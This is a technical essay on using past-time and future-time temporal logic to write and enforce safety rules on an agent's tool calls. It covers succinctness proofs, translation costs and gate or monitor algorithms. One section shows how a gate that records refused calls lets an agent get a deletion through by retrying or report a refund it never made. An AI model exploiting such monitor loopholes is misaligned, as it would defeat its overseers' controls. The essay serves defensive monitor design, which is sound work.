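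The hard part is showing that a pure-past formula can always express "salvageable". *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert) credits Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck with proving in 1985 that every formula with past and future operators has an equivalent in which the future-time operators appear only as GF ("infinitely often") and FG ("from some point on, always"), each in front of a pure-past formula. Chang, Manna and Pnueli built on this work, and their 1992 paper is the usual reference for the theorem about safety. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2021) notes that an independent proof follows from results by Wolfgang Thomas.

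The restriction to properties that LTL can express excludes some safety properties. Roşu shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, so no notation with finite formulas can cover them all. In the shop example, "never more refunds than approvals" is a safety property because no later event can undo a violation, but LTL cannot express it because checking it requires an unlimited count.

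Safety-LTL expresses exactly the same safety properties using only future-time operators. With every negation moved inward to apply only to atomic propositions, a Safety-LTL formula may contain "next", "always" and weak until, but not F or strong U. Chang, Manna and Pnueli also proved this equivalence, though Cimatti and colleagues (2022) describe that proof as only a sketch and say that some authors still presented the question as open in 2021. Both forms guarantee a safety property by their syntax alone, but the past-time form is a little easier to check by eye because any pure-past formula may follow the G, regardless of its negations.

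### Which form is easier to read and write

Since past-time operators make no new rules expressible, their advocates often appeal to clarity. Havelund and Roşu (2003), in *Efficient monitoring of safety properties*, take the requirement that a request must precede every response. The past-time version, G(response → O request), follows the sentence almost word for word. Their future-time version is

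¬(¬request U (response ∧ ¬request))

or "it is false that there is no request until there is a response without a request". Markey, in *Past is for Free*, gives the same pair of formulas for requests and grants, and adds that past-time operators make specifications "easier and more natural".

This comparison makes the future-time operators look rather worse than they are, because the contorted formula expresses weak until using only strong until and negation. With the weak-until operator W, the same requirement is ¬response W request, "no response until a request", which is shorter than the past-time version and about as clear. Manna and Pnueli give the past-time and W versions one after the other, and explain the first as a statement about every response and the second as a statement about the first response, if there is one.

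The case for the past-time version is stronger when the rule is more complicated. Changing O approve to ¬revoke S approve makes approvals revocable, and everything a deletion requires is still to the right of the arrow. The future-time version needs a second condition that begins at each revocation and repeats the first, so a reader has to work out what a deletion requires from both.

Markey, in *Temporal logic with forgettable past*, a set of slides, uses a different example: a paper can be accepted only if somebody submitted it earlier. The slides begin with a plausible future-time attempt:

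G(¬submit) → G(¬accepted)

This formula only says that a paper that nobody ever submits is never accepted. It permits acceptance first and submission afterwards. The slides then give a past-time formula and an until formula as initially equivalent versions of the rule:

- ¬F(accepted ∧ Y H ¬submit)
- ¬(¬submit U accepted)

Even this pair is not equivalent under the usual convention for Y. If the acceptance is the first event, Y H ¬submit is false, so the past-time formula permits the acceptance, while the until formula forbids it. Writing the past-time rule as G(accepted → Y O submit) removes the difference. So even specialists can make mistakes at position 0 in the supposedly natural notation.

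Putting "once" inside a future-time rule can also cause mistakes. Laroussinie and colleagues consider an alarm that has a reset button and must not ring unless there has been a problem. The natural attempt is G(reset → G(alarm → O problem)). But "once" also covers the time before the reset, so a problem from then can still justify an alarm afterward. For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be to let an approval from an earlier session count in the present one. Laroussinie and colleagues introduce an extra operator, N ("from now on"), which discards the earlier history. For this particular rule, weak until is enough, because G(reset → (¬alarm W problem)) depends only on what happens from the reset onward.

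Cimatti and colleagues' 2021 paper offers a direct counterexample to the clarity argument. Its future-time formula is p₁ R (p₂ R p₃), where φ R ψ ("release") requires ψ to hold up to and including the first moment when φ holds, or forever if φ never does. The paper compares it with this past-time version, which it calls "arguably more intricate":

G(H p₃ ∨ O(p₂ ∧ O p₁ ∧ H p₃))

That is true of the formula as printed, but there is a simpler one, G(¬p₃ → Y O(p₂ ∧ O p₁)). If p₁ is a search, p₂ an approval and p₃ the absence of a deletion, it requires each deletion to come after an approval that came after a search. Most readers would probably find this easier to understand than two nested releases. Examples like this depend heavily on how hard the author has looked for a good formula with past-time and with future-time operators.

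The most practical objection to past-time operators is that developers can do without them. According to Shadow's documentation, its compiler does not support them, and most safety properties can be expressed anyway. The theorems above support the stronger claim that every safety property expressible in LTL can be expressed without them. For the simplest precondition, Shadow's users don't even have to write a formula. They name the two tools in must_call_before and the compiler produces the formula, so they never see whether it uses past or future operators. But the documentation lists no ready-made rule for an approval that somebody can revoke or that one action uses up. Past-time operators would help most with those rules, because the author must otherwise write the longer future-time formula by hand.

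The claim that past-time operators make these rules clearer rests on examples like these. There seems to be no published study in which people or language models write the same rules with both past-time and future-time operators, though such experiments could settle how much the past-time operators help.

Related studies give some reason not to trust intuition here. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether given temporal-logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish a task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average they were right 45% of the time. The researchers remark that people often claim such specifications are interpretable but rarely test the claim. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) catalogues misconceptions about LTL by having people translate between formulas and English, but it does not compare past-time with future-time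 operators. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people wrote more correct specifications with ready-made property patterns than with LTL or an event-processing language. That result supports rules like must_call_before more than it supports either past-time or future-time operators.

The closest evidence on language models comes from *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), in which models translated written requirements into LTL using only F, G and U. The models did better when the phrases of a requirement mapped directly onto operators and propositions. This might favour the past-time formula G(delete → O approve), which has the same parts in the same order as "delete only if there was once an approval". However, on one requirement the models often wrote the "if … then" in the wrong direction. Reversing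 the arrow in the past-time formula would require a deletion at every step from the first approval on. The future-time formula ¬delete W approve has no arrow to reverse, although a model could still swap its two events.

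## When past-time formulas are shorter and when they are longer

The past-time and future-time versions of the shop's rules differ in length by only a few symbols. For some other rules, the future-time version is too long for anyone to write out, and for others the past-time version is too long.

### What "exponentially more succinct" means

The size of a formula is the number of symbols in it, counting operators, connectives and atomic propositions. To compare two logics, researchers take a family of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which a larger n usually means more atomic propositions. By the definition that Artale and colleagues use, logic L can be exponentially more succinct than logic L′ if some family meets two conditions:

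- L has a formula for each Pₙ whose size grows at most in proportion to n.
- Every L′ formula for Pₙ has a size of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c > 0 and all large enough n.

The words "can be" matter, because one family is enough. The definition is silent about typical rules, and it allows a second family to show the opposite. Three comparisons are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | Traces | Can the past-time side be exponentially shorter? | Can the future-time side be exponentially shorter? |
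|---|---|---|---|
| LTL with past operators added, against LTL | infinite | yes | no |
| pLTL against LTLf | finite | yes | yes |
| G(pLTL) against Safety-LTL | infinite | yes | yes |

The answer in the first row is "no" because every LTL formula is also a formula of LTL with past, so the extra operators can shorten formulas but never lengthen them. This comparison is probably the source of the common statement that past-time LTL is exponentially more succinct than LTL. Markey's 2003 paper is titled *Temporal logic with past is exponentially more succinct*. The statement is true when past operators are added to LTL, but false for logics that have only past operators, which most gates would use.

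### A short past-time formula with no short future-time version

The proof for finite traces comes from a 2023 paper by Artale and colleagues and its 2025 journal version, *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues). Both versions contain small errors that are easy to fix, and the proof below corrects them.

This example cannot use the shop's assumption that only one proposition is true at each step. Each event is now a tool call with n + 1 yes/no settings, p₀ to pₙ, such as "external recipient" or "bulk operation". The property Aₙ holds when some later event matches the first event on all n + 1 settings.

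**The past-time formula.** Let "first" stand for ¬Y true, which holds only at position 0. Then O(first ∧ pᵢ) means, at any position, that pᵢ was true in the first event. Aₙ is therefore

O(Y true ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(first ∧ pᵢ)))

where ⋀ᵢ joins the conditions for i = 0 to n with "and", and ↔ means "has the same truth value as". Each additional setting adds the same few symbols, so the size is linear in n.

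The Y true keeps the first event from counting as a match for itself. Both papers leave it out and give pᵢ ↔ Y O(first ∧ pᵢ), relying on the inner Y to exclude position 0. That fails if every setting is off in the first event, because both sides of each ↔ are then false at position 0 and the formula accepts the trace even if it contains no other event.

Suppose that an LTLf formula ψ of size m also expresses Aₙ, the property that some later event matches the first. A future-time formula has the same value at position k as it would if the trace began there, so ψ is true at k exactly when some event after k matches the event at k. Therefore F ψ means that some two events match, and ¬F ψ, which has size m + 2, means that all events are different.

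Putting F in front of the past-time formula does not turn it into a statement about arbitrary pairs, because "first" still refers to position 0 wherever a monitor evaluates the formula.

**From formulas to automata.** A nondeterministic finite automaton reads a trace one event at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It may have several possible moves at each event, and it accepts the trace if some sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. A standard construction turns any formula of size m, with past operators, future operators or both, into such an automaton with at most 2^(cm) states, where c is a constant. A property that needs an enormous automaton therefore needs a long formula.

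**The automaton for "all events are different".** The settings p₁ to pₙ have 2ⁿ combinations. If a list of events contains each combination once, in a fixed order, and p₀ can be on or off in each event, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible lists. For n = 4, there are 16 combinations and 65,536 lists.

For a list K, let K′ be the same list with p₀ switched in every event. No two events match in the trace K followed by K′, so the automaton must accept this trace. Let L be any other list. K and L differ in p₀ for at least one combination, so K and L′ agree there. The trace K followed by L′ therefore contains a match, and the automaton must reject it.

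Suppose the automaton has one run that accepts K followed by K′ and another that accepts L followed by L′, and it is in the same state after K in the first run as after L in the second. It could then read K and continue with L′ as in the second run, so it would accept K followed by L′, which is a contradiction. Each list therefore needs its own state, and the automaton has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states.

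When n = 1, each list has two events, with p₁ off in the first and on in the second. If p₀ is off and then on in K, and off in both events of L, then p₀ is on in both events of L′. The second events of K and L′ match because both have p₀ and p₁ on. There are four lists and at least four states.

Since ¬F ψ has size m + 2, the construction gives 2^(c(m+2)) ≥ 2^(2ⁿ), so m ≥ 2ⁿ/c − 2. Every LTLf formula for Aₙ is therefore at least exponentially long in n. Exponential length is also enough, because the formula can have one case for each of the 2^(n+1) possible first events, saying that the first event has those settings and a later event has them too.

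The bound of 2^(2ⁿ) states holds for the negation of "some two events match", but the papers apply it to the property itself, where it is false. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which event will recur, store it and check for a match, using 2^(n+1) + 2 states, or 34 for n = 4. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about formula length, because negating a formula adds only one symbol, so a short formula for either property would give a short formula for the other.

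### Running the trace backwards

We can prove the opposite gap without a new automaton. Replacing Y with X, O with F, H with G and S with U in any pure-past formula gives a pure-future formula of the same size. The new formula's value at the first position of the reversed trace equals the old formula's value at the last position of the original trace. The reverse replacements turn a pure-future formula into a pure-past one in the same way.

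The reverse of Aₙ is "some earlier event matches the last event on all settings". With "last" standing for ¬X true, a short future-time formula for it is

F(X true ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ F(last ∧ pᵢ)))

If a short pure-past formula also expressed this property, reversing it would give a short LTLf formula for Aₙ, which does not exist. So LTLf can be exponentially more succinct than pLTL as well, and neither logic is always shorter. (The two papers' own formula for the reversed property has the mirror image of the slip at position 0, this time at the last event.)

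"Some earlier event matches this one" is a statement about the past, but it is difficult to express with past-time operators because O moves the evaluation back to the earlier event, and from there a pure-past formula cannot refer to the present event again. A past-time formula can refer to the first event from any position, so past-time operators are better suited to comparing events with the beginning of the trace than to comparing the present event with an arbitrary earlier one.

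Much of the interest in these results comes from synthesis, the task of finding a strategy that makes a formula true whatever the environment does. In the worst case, synthesis takes doubly exponential time from LTLf formulas and singly exponential time from pLTL formulas. For Aₙ, the past-time route is faster even when time is measured in n instead of formula length, so longer pLTL formulas don't explain the difference. Artale and colleagues calculate that the past-time route takes singly exponential time in n, while the future-time route can take triply exponential time because the doubly exponential algorithm starts with an exponentially long formula. For the reversed property, the past-time formula is the exponentially long one, which offsets the faster algorithm, and both routes take doubly exponential time.

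*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* reports the same pattern for infinite traces when comparing LTL with PPLTL+, which is built from pure-past formulas and can express the same properties as LTL. A formula in either logic can be exponentially shorter than its equivalent in the other, but synthesis takes exponentially less computation for PPLTL+.

### The gap for rules that a gate can enforce

Aₙ requires a match to occur, so a trace without one may still gain one later. It is therefore not a rule about preconditions. A gate enforces safety properties, for which the relevant comparison is between G(pLTL) and Safety-LTL.

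Laroussinie and colleagues gave the first proof that LTL with past can be exponentially more succinct than LTL, and their formula happens to be a safety rule. In terms of tool calls, let p₁ to pₙ be a call's settings and let p₀ be a flag that records whether somebody approved the call. The rule treats the first call as a precedent: "any call that matches the first on all n settings must also match its approval flag". With past-time operators it is

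G((⋀ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (pᵢ ↔ O(first ∧ pᵢ))) → (p₀ ↔ O(first ∧ p₀)))

Suppose a future-time formula φ is equivalent to this rule at the start of every trace. Then G φ applies the rule from each call onwards, so it means "any two calls with the same n settings have the same approval flag". An automaton for G φ must record the flag for every combination of settings it has seen. In terms of the lists above, it must accept K repeated for ever and reject every trace that begins with K followed by a different list L. It therefore needs 2^(2ⁿ) states, and φ must be exponentially long.

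When the future-time rule is written as one case per possible first call, its formula grows from 320 occurrences of settings and flags for n = 4 to 45,056 for n = 10. The past-time formula grows from 10 occurrences to 22 over the same range.

A shorter future-time formula might exist for small n, because the theorem rules out very little there. How much it rules out depends on the constant c in the automaton construction. With c = 4, a value that Laroussinie and colleagues use in a similar construction, the theorem excludes only formulas with fewer than 3 symbols for n = 4, and fewer than 255 for n = 10. It is therefore unclear how much the exponential growth, though certain, matters in practice for a rule with four settings.

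Naming and reusing repeated parts would not shorten the future-time formula either, because, as Laroussinie and colleagues point out, it needs exponentially many *different* subformulas. They also show that adding their operator N ("from now on") to LTL with past can make formulas exponentially shorter again. For example, putting G N in front of the precedent rule gives the rule about any two calls, which has no short formula even in LTL with past. But adding N also makes it harder to check a system against a formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, with or without past operators, and EXPSPACE-complete with N.

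The precedent rule already has the form "always α" with α pure-past, and every Safety-LTL formula is an LTL formula. So G(pLTL) can be exponentially more succinct than Safety-LTL, as Artale and colleagues conclude. However, their formula has ↔ in place of the main arrow, so a call with the same approval flag as the first would also need the same settings. If this held from every call onwards, a run could contain at most two different kinds of call, and a much smaller automaton could keep track of them, so the automaton argument works only with the one-way arrow.

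### The opposite gap for safety rules

The literature is confusing on whether Safety-LTL can also be exponentially more succinct than G(pLTL). Artale and colleagues listed the question as open in 2023 and again in the 2025 journal version. *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 paper for an exponential lower bound, which that paper does not prove.

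The gap does exist, and a rule for agents shows it. Suppose the supervisor can reject a proposed call, and the trace records the rejected call's n settings. The rule is "after each rejection, the next call that runs must differ from the rejected one in at least one setting". It stops an agent from simply trying the same thing again. With future-time operators it is

G(reject → ⋁ᵢ ((pᵢ ∧ (¬run W (run ∧ ¬pᵢ))) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ (¬run W (run ∧ pᵢ)))))

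where ⋁ᵢ joins the alternatives for i = 1 to n with "or". Each alternative says that setting i has one value in the rejected call and the other value in the next call that runs, if there is one. The formula mentions each setting four times, so its size is linear in n, and it belongs to Safety-LTL.

Suppose that G α expresses the same rule, where α is a pure-past formula with m subformulas, counting α itself. The truth values of these subformulas at an event depend only on that event and on their values at the previous event. So if two traces end with the same values for all m subformulas, and the same events follow both, α has the same truth value at each of those later events.

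Some traces begin with a search, continue with one rejection for each combination of settings in some set, and contain no call that has run. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. For any two different sets, some combination v belongs to only one of them. If a call with settings v runs next, it breaks the rule in one trace and not in the other. α can't have failed before that call in either trace, because both could still have ended without breaking the rule. α must therefore give different results from that call onwards, so the m values already differed before the call.

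Each of the 2^(2ⁿ) sets must therefore have a different pattern of truth values for the m subformulas. There are only 2^m patterns, so m is at least 2ⁿ. With n = 10 settings, a past-time version of the rule needs at least 1,024 subformulas.

How large the gap can become is an open question. Artale and colleagues propose F(⋀ᵢ (pᵢ U qᵢ)) as a candidate for a larger gap. This formula requires a moment from which each pᵢ stays true until its own qᵢ occurs. The q's may occur in any order, and the only past-time version they know of lists every order. They conjecture that any past-time version with a single F in front has size at least n!, which is 3,628,800 for n = 10, and they expect the same for the corresponding safety rules.

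### What translation costs

The proofs above give lower limits on how much a formula must grow in the worst case. The best general translations do much worse than these limits:

| Translation | Growth with the best known method | Growth that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf to pLTL | triply exponential | exponential |
| pLTL to LTLf | triply exponential | exponential |
| LTL with past to LTL | triply exponential | exponential |
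| Safety-LTL to G(pLTL) | triply exponential | exponential |
| LTL with only X and G to G(pLTL) without S | exponential | exponential |

Triply exponential means on the order of 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), which has 78 digits when n = 3. The three exponentials in the translation from LTLf to pLTL come from three steps. The first builds a nondeterministic automaton from the formula, and the second makes it deterministic, so that only one move is possible at each point. The third uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to split the result into a chain of very simple automata, each of which corresponds directly to a past-time formula. In 2026, Artale and colleagues knew of only one implementation of the third step and none of the whole translation for safety formulas.

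Gabbay's separation method is no escape. Its known algorithms are non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials limits their growth.

Some restricted logics have much better methods. In 2023 Artale and colleagues published a direct translation for formulas whose only temporal operators are X and F. They first showed that its output has size at most 2^O(n²), and the 2026 paper lowers this bound to 2^O(n). The output is a pure-past formula with a single F in front. The central idea is to write a sequence of events in reverse. For example, F(approve ∧ F pay), "an approval and later a payment", becomes F(pay ∧ O approve), "a payment and earlier an approval".

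When a formula branches, the algorithm first separates the branches. For example, it splits F(search ∧ F approve ∧ F notify) into F(search ∧ F approve) and F(search ∧ F notify). This is sound even if different searches satisfy the two parts, because the earlier of the two searches comes before both the approval and the message. The algorithm then reverses each branch and joins them:

F(O(approve ∧ O search) ∧ O(notify ∧ O search))

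The exponential growth comes from an earlier step, which moves every "or" to the outside. This step turns a formula with n conditions of the form "if pᵢ, then later qᵢ" into 2ⁿ alternatives.

A 2024 proof shows that this growth is unavoidable if the past-time formula cannot use S. Even formulas whose only temporal operator is F can be exponentially shorter than equivalent past-time formulas with Y, weak Y, O and H, and the reverse also holds. The proof uses rules for separating two sets of traces, where a separation in k steps corresponds to a formula of size k, and shows that some separations need at least 2ⁿ steps. It uses these rules because the usual automaton method is too weak for these fragments.

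The growth also occurs in formulas that were not specially constructed. When Artale and colleagues ran their program on random formulas of about 5 to 50 symbols, the size of the output grew exponentially in most cases, while its nesting depth grew linearly. Random formulas are a harsh test, though, because people rarely nest temporal operators and connectives at random when they write rules.

Negating a formula before and after translation lets the same algorithm handle safety formulas with X and G. It does not handle weak until, which nearly every precondition rule needs, because the splitting step fails. F((p₁ U q₁) ∧ (p₂ U q₂)) requires both conditions to hold from the same moment, but after splitting, the two halves could hold from different moments.

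According to Artale and colleagues, finite-trace planning patterns with at most two nested temporal operators have past-time versions of polynomial size. These patterns include every Declare template, and therefore the single-use rule.

### Which agent rules are affected

The three everyday rules grow only linearly in translation. The first requires that an approval happened at some time, the second requires that it is still in force, and the third makes each approval good for one action. If the shop adds more events that cancel an approval, both versions of the "still in force" rule list them.

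Comparing calls with the first call does not by itself cause exponential growth either. "Every call keeps the first call's settings" is G ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O(first ∧ pᵢ)) with past-time operators. The future-time version is shorter:

⋀ᵢ (G pᵢ ∨ G ¬pᵢ)

Each setting is either always on or always off. This works because the rule constrains each setting separately. The precedent rule compares the same calls on the same settings, but it applies only if *all* n settings match, so a future-time formula can't handle them one at a time.

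The precedent rule is rather artificial. A more likely rule is "run a call only if somebody has approved a call with the same n settings". Every LTL formula for this rule is exponentially long, whether it uses past operators, future operators or both.

The proof is like the earlier ones. An automaton for the rule must accept approvals for any set of combinations, followed by one call for each combination in the set. If it could reach the same state after the approvals for two different sets, it would also accept each set's approvals followed by the other set's calls. At least one of those two traces contains a call that nobody approved. So the automaton needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, one for each set, and the formula has size at least 2ⁿ/c.

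A formula that grows with the number of argument values is impractical for realistic arguments, because even a 32-bit record number, written as 32 yes/no propositions, has about 4.3 billion possible values. With variables, the formula ∀r. (delete(r) → O approve(r)) has the same length however many records there are. For rules that tie an approval to a particular call, a rule's author therefore gains far more from using variables than from choosing between past-time and future-time operators.

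## Checking each tool call as it arrives

The value of a past-time formula at an event depends only on that event and on a few true/false values kept from the previous one, so a gate can decide each proposed call without rereading the whole trace.

### One-step equations

Take φ S ψ, and let j be the position at which ψ held. If j is the present position, then ψ holds now and nothing else matters. If j is earlier, then φ must hold now, and what remains of the condition is that φ S ψ held at the previous event. Therefore:

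φ S ψ now = ψ now, or (φ now and φ S ψ before)

Setting φ to "true" gives the equation for O, and the other operators have similar equations. The last column of the table gives the value to use for "before" at position 0, where there is no earlier event.

| Formula | Value now | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | φ before | false |
| O φ | φ now, or O φ before | false |
| H φ | φ now, and H φ before | true |
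| φ S ψ | ψ now, or (φ now and φ S ψ before) | false |
| φ WS ψ | ψ now, or (φ now and φ WS ψ before) | true |

Havelund and Roşu give the same equations for O, H and S, but their equation for weak "since" mistakenly has S instead of WS on the right-hand side. As written, it makes ¬revoke WS approve true after "search" and false after "search, notify", although nobody has revoked anything.

### From the equations to a monitor

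Havelund and Roşu's algorithm takes a formula and writes a program that monitors it. It numbers the subformulas from 0 to m, giving each formula a lower number than its parts, so the whole formula is number 0. The program has two arrays of m + 1 bits. The array *pre* holds the value of every subformula at the previous event, and *now* holds the values at the present event. At each event the program does three things:

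1. It fills *now* from number m down to number 0, so that it computes the parts of a formula before the formula itself.
2. It reports a violation if *now*[0] is false.
3. It copies *now* into *pre*.

Checking each event takes time proportional to m, so checking a trace of n events takes time proportional to n × m. Memory use stays at 2(m + 1) bits, however long the trace becomes.

The shop's "still in force" rule, delete → (¬revoke S approve), has six subformulas, so m is 5 and the arrays take 12 bits. This is the run "search, approve, delete, revoke, delete", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The program works up each column from the bottom:

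| Number | Subformula | 0: search | 1: approve | 2: delete | 3: revoke | 4: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | delete → (¬revoke S approve) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | delete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ¬revoke S approve | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ¬revoke | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | revoke | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | approve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 2 there is no new approval, but ¬revoke is true and "since" was true at position 1, so "since" remains true and the deletion is allowed. The revocation at position 3 makes "since" false. At position 4, ¬revoke is true again, but "since" was false at position 3 and there is no new approval, so "since" remains false and the second deletion violates the rule.

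Only one value from the previous column ever matters, the one for number 2. The other rows depend on the present event alone. The program can therefore shrink to a single stored bit b, which starts as false and changes at each event like this:

b := approve or (b and not revoke)

The rule permits a deletion if b is true after this update. A programmer would write the same flag by hand, but here a fixed procedure derives it from the formula.

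Roşu generalizes this saving to a monitor that stores one bit per temporal operator, and proves that no monitor can use fewer bits in general. Suppose there are k kinds of action, each with an unrelated condition containing one past-time operator. Any of the actions may come next, so the monitor has to track whether each of the k conditions holds. There are 2ᵏ possible combinations, which take k bits to tell apart.

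A particular rule may need fewer bits than Roşu's method gives it. The single-use rule, pay → Y(¬pay S approve), gets two bits, one for each of its temporal operators, Y and S ("since"). After every event, both bits hold the latest value of ¬pay S approve, so one bit is enough if the gate reads it before updating it with the payment.

Roşu's version also checks the first event for violations. Havelund and Roşu's printed program uses that event only to fill *pre* and starts checking at the second, so a gate that copied it would miss a run that opens with a deletion. Roşu's version sets the stored bits to false before the run begins and then treats every event the same way.

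These computations are fast. Ulus reports that Reelay, a library of past-time monitors, takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation, depending on the size of the message and how it is transmitted. Havelund and Roşu expected evaluating the atomic propositions to be the slow part, and proposed rearranging the generated code so that it evaluates a proposition only when the result depends on it. This could matter for an agent if a proposition such as "the recipient is a known customer" requires a database query.

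### Turning the monitor into a gate

A monitor reads events that have already happened, whereas a gate has to decide before the call runs. The two arrays make this change easy:

1. The gate fills *now* as if the proposed call had run, and leaves *pre* alone.
2. If *now*[0] is true, it copies *now* into *pre* and permits the call.
3. If *now*[0] is false, it refuses the call and discards *now*.

Approvals and revocations come from the supervisor, so the gate updates *pre* without checking them against the rule. The gate must finish all the steps for one call before starting the next. Otherwise, it could use the same approval to allow two payments proposed at the same time.

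Discarding *now* after a refusal is a deliberate choice, and it differs from Havelund and Roşu's program, which copies *now* into *pre* even after a violation. That is right for a monitor, because the offending event really occurred. If a gate did the same, its trace would contain deletions and payments that never happened, and its later decisions could be wrong. The table shows three cases in which the gate refuses a call and the agent then tries something else:

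| Rules | Events | Last call if the gate records the refused call as run | Last call if the gate discards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete → ¬Y revoke | revoke, delete (refused), delete | permitted | refused |
| pay → O search; notify → O pay | pay (refused), notify | permitted | refused |
| pay → O search; pay → Y(¬pay S approve) | approve, pay (refused), search, pay | refused | permitted |

The rule in the first row forbids a deletion immediately after a revocation. If the gate records the refused deletion as run, the event before the second attempt is a deletion instead of a revocation, so the agent can make the deletion by trying twice. The rule in the second row lets the agent tell a customer about a refund only after making it, but the recorded payment satisfies this rule, so the agent can report a refund it never made. In the third row, the same error makes the gate too strict. The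 gate refused the payment because the agent had not looked up the record, but the approval now counts as used, so the agent needs another one.

Testing rules one at a time can easily miss this mistake, because some rules give the same results on their own however the gate treats refused calls. The "still in force" condition doesn't mention deletions, so a refused deletion cannot affect it. The single-use rule on its own refuses a payment only when no unused approval exists, so recording the refused payment doesn't use up an approval.

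A gate can also record each refusal as a "refused" event, so that rules can refer to it. For example, delete → (¬refused S approve) requires a fresh approval after any refusal. But a refusal can then be the previous event, which affects every rule that uses Y. In the trace "revoke, refused, delete", the event before the deletion is not a revocation, so delete → ¬Y revoke permits the deletion. The author has to write delete → ¬Y(refused S revoke), which looks back past any refusals. If the shop wants refusals only for later inspection, it can keep them in a separate log that the formulas don't use.

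### Monitoring the future-time versions

A future-time formula also has a one-step equation:

φ W ψ now = ψ now, or (φ now and φ W ψ from the next event on)

The equation refers to a value that does not exist yet, so a monitor cannot look it up. One solution is formula progression. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula as a condition on the rest of the run. For ¬delete W approve, an approval turns the formula into "true", a deletion turns it into "false", and any other event leaves it unchanged.

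The "still in force" rule takes a little more work. Let w be ¬delete W approve, and let g be G(revoke → w). The future-time version of the rule is then w ∧ g, and on the run from before it progresses like this:

| Event | Condition on the rest of the run |
|---|---|
| (start) | w ∧ g |
| search | w ∧ g |
| approve | g |
| delete | g |
| revoke | w ∧ g |
| delete | false |

The approval fulfils w, and the revocation brings it back. Apart from "false", only two formulas ever appear, so a gate can record whether w is outstanding in one bit. That bit is always the opposite of the bit b in the past-time monitor, so for this rule the two approaches amount to the same program.

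Future-time monitors usually give one of three verdicts. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, define them by what could still happen:

- "Satisfied" means that every continuation of the trace satisfies the formula.
- "Violated" means that every continuation violates it.
- "Inconclusive" covers everything else.

For ¬delete W approve, the verdict is "inconclusive" after a search and permanently "satisfied" after an approval. A gate should permit the call in both cases and refuse it only when the verdict is "violated". The past-time monitor does not distinguish "satisfied" from "inconclusive". The only drawback for a gate is that it cannot stop monitoring a rule once no later event can break it.

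For the rule about refunds and messages, G(pay → F notify), the verdict is always "inconclusive", since later events can still fulfil or break it. Aerial, a monitoring tool that Basin and colleagues describe, handles rules with a deadline for the later event by storing an expression in place of a verdict and resolving it as further events arrive. A gate can't wait for those events, because it must allow or block the refund before it goes out.

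Progression can also recognize a violation too late. Brunello and colleagues use a deliberately clumsy formula that, in the shop's terms, looks like this:

G(¬delete ∨ (X search ∧ X ¬search))

A rule that permits a deletion only if the next event both is and is not a search forbids all deletions. After a deletion, progression leaves a condition that contains search ∧ ¬search. A monitor that doesn't detect the contradiction reports "inconclusive", lets the deletion run and detects the violation one event later. Simple contradictions are easy to detect, but detecting all of them requires testing whether any continuation can satisfy the remaining formula, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL.

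Brunello and colleagues prove that this delay never occurs for rules of the form G α on finite traces, where α is pure-past. The monitor detects every violation as soon as it evaluates the formula on the trace so far. Whoever writes the rule must still attach the condition to the right event. For example, G(¬Y delete) forbids deletions indirectly, but it is still true at the deletion itself because Y refers to the previous event. A gate would permit the deletion and then refuse every later call, including the one that ends the run.

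### Automata and their size

Many monitoring tools translate the formula into a deterministic automaton before the run, rather than rewriting the formula during it. Each event then needs only one table lookup, but the table can be large. According to *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020), the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula for LTLf, but is at most singly exponential for pLTL.

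The bound for pLTL also follows from the update equations. A formula with k temporal operators needs k stored bits, so an automaton with one state for each bit pattern has at most 2ᵏ states. De Giacomo and colleagues derive the same bound differently. They replace each past-time operator with its future-time mirror image and build an alternating automaton, a compact automaton that can require several branches to accept at once. A 1981 theorem then gives a deterministic automaton for the reversed traces in one exponential step. The usual translation of LTLf also starts from an alternating automaton but needs two exponential steps, one to remove the alternation and one to make the result deterministic.

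The double exponential can occur in a rule that a gate could enforce. The earlier rule "after each rejection, the next call that runs must differ from the rejected one in at least one of n settings" has a short future-time formula, but a monitor has to distinguish all possible sets of rejected combinations. For n = 10, a deterministic automaton therefore needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ states, too many for any computer to store in a table.

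A gate could avoid building the table by keeping one bit for each of the 1,024 combinations (128 bytes in total), or a list of the combinations rejected since the last call that ran. Progression in effect produces such a list, because each new rejection adds one condition to the formula. Past-time operators wouldn't help with this rule, because its shortest past-time formula has at least 1,024 subformulas. More generally, De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the smaller automaton is an advantage only for properties with a reasonably short past-time formula, because translating a future-time formula into a past-time one first can take more work than the smaller automaton saves.

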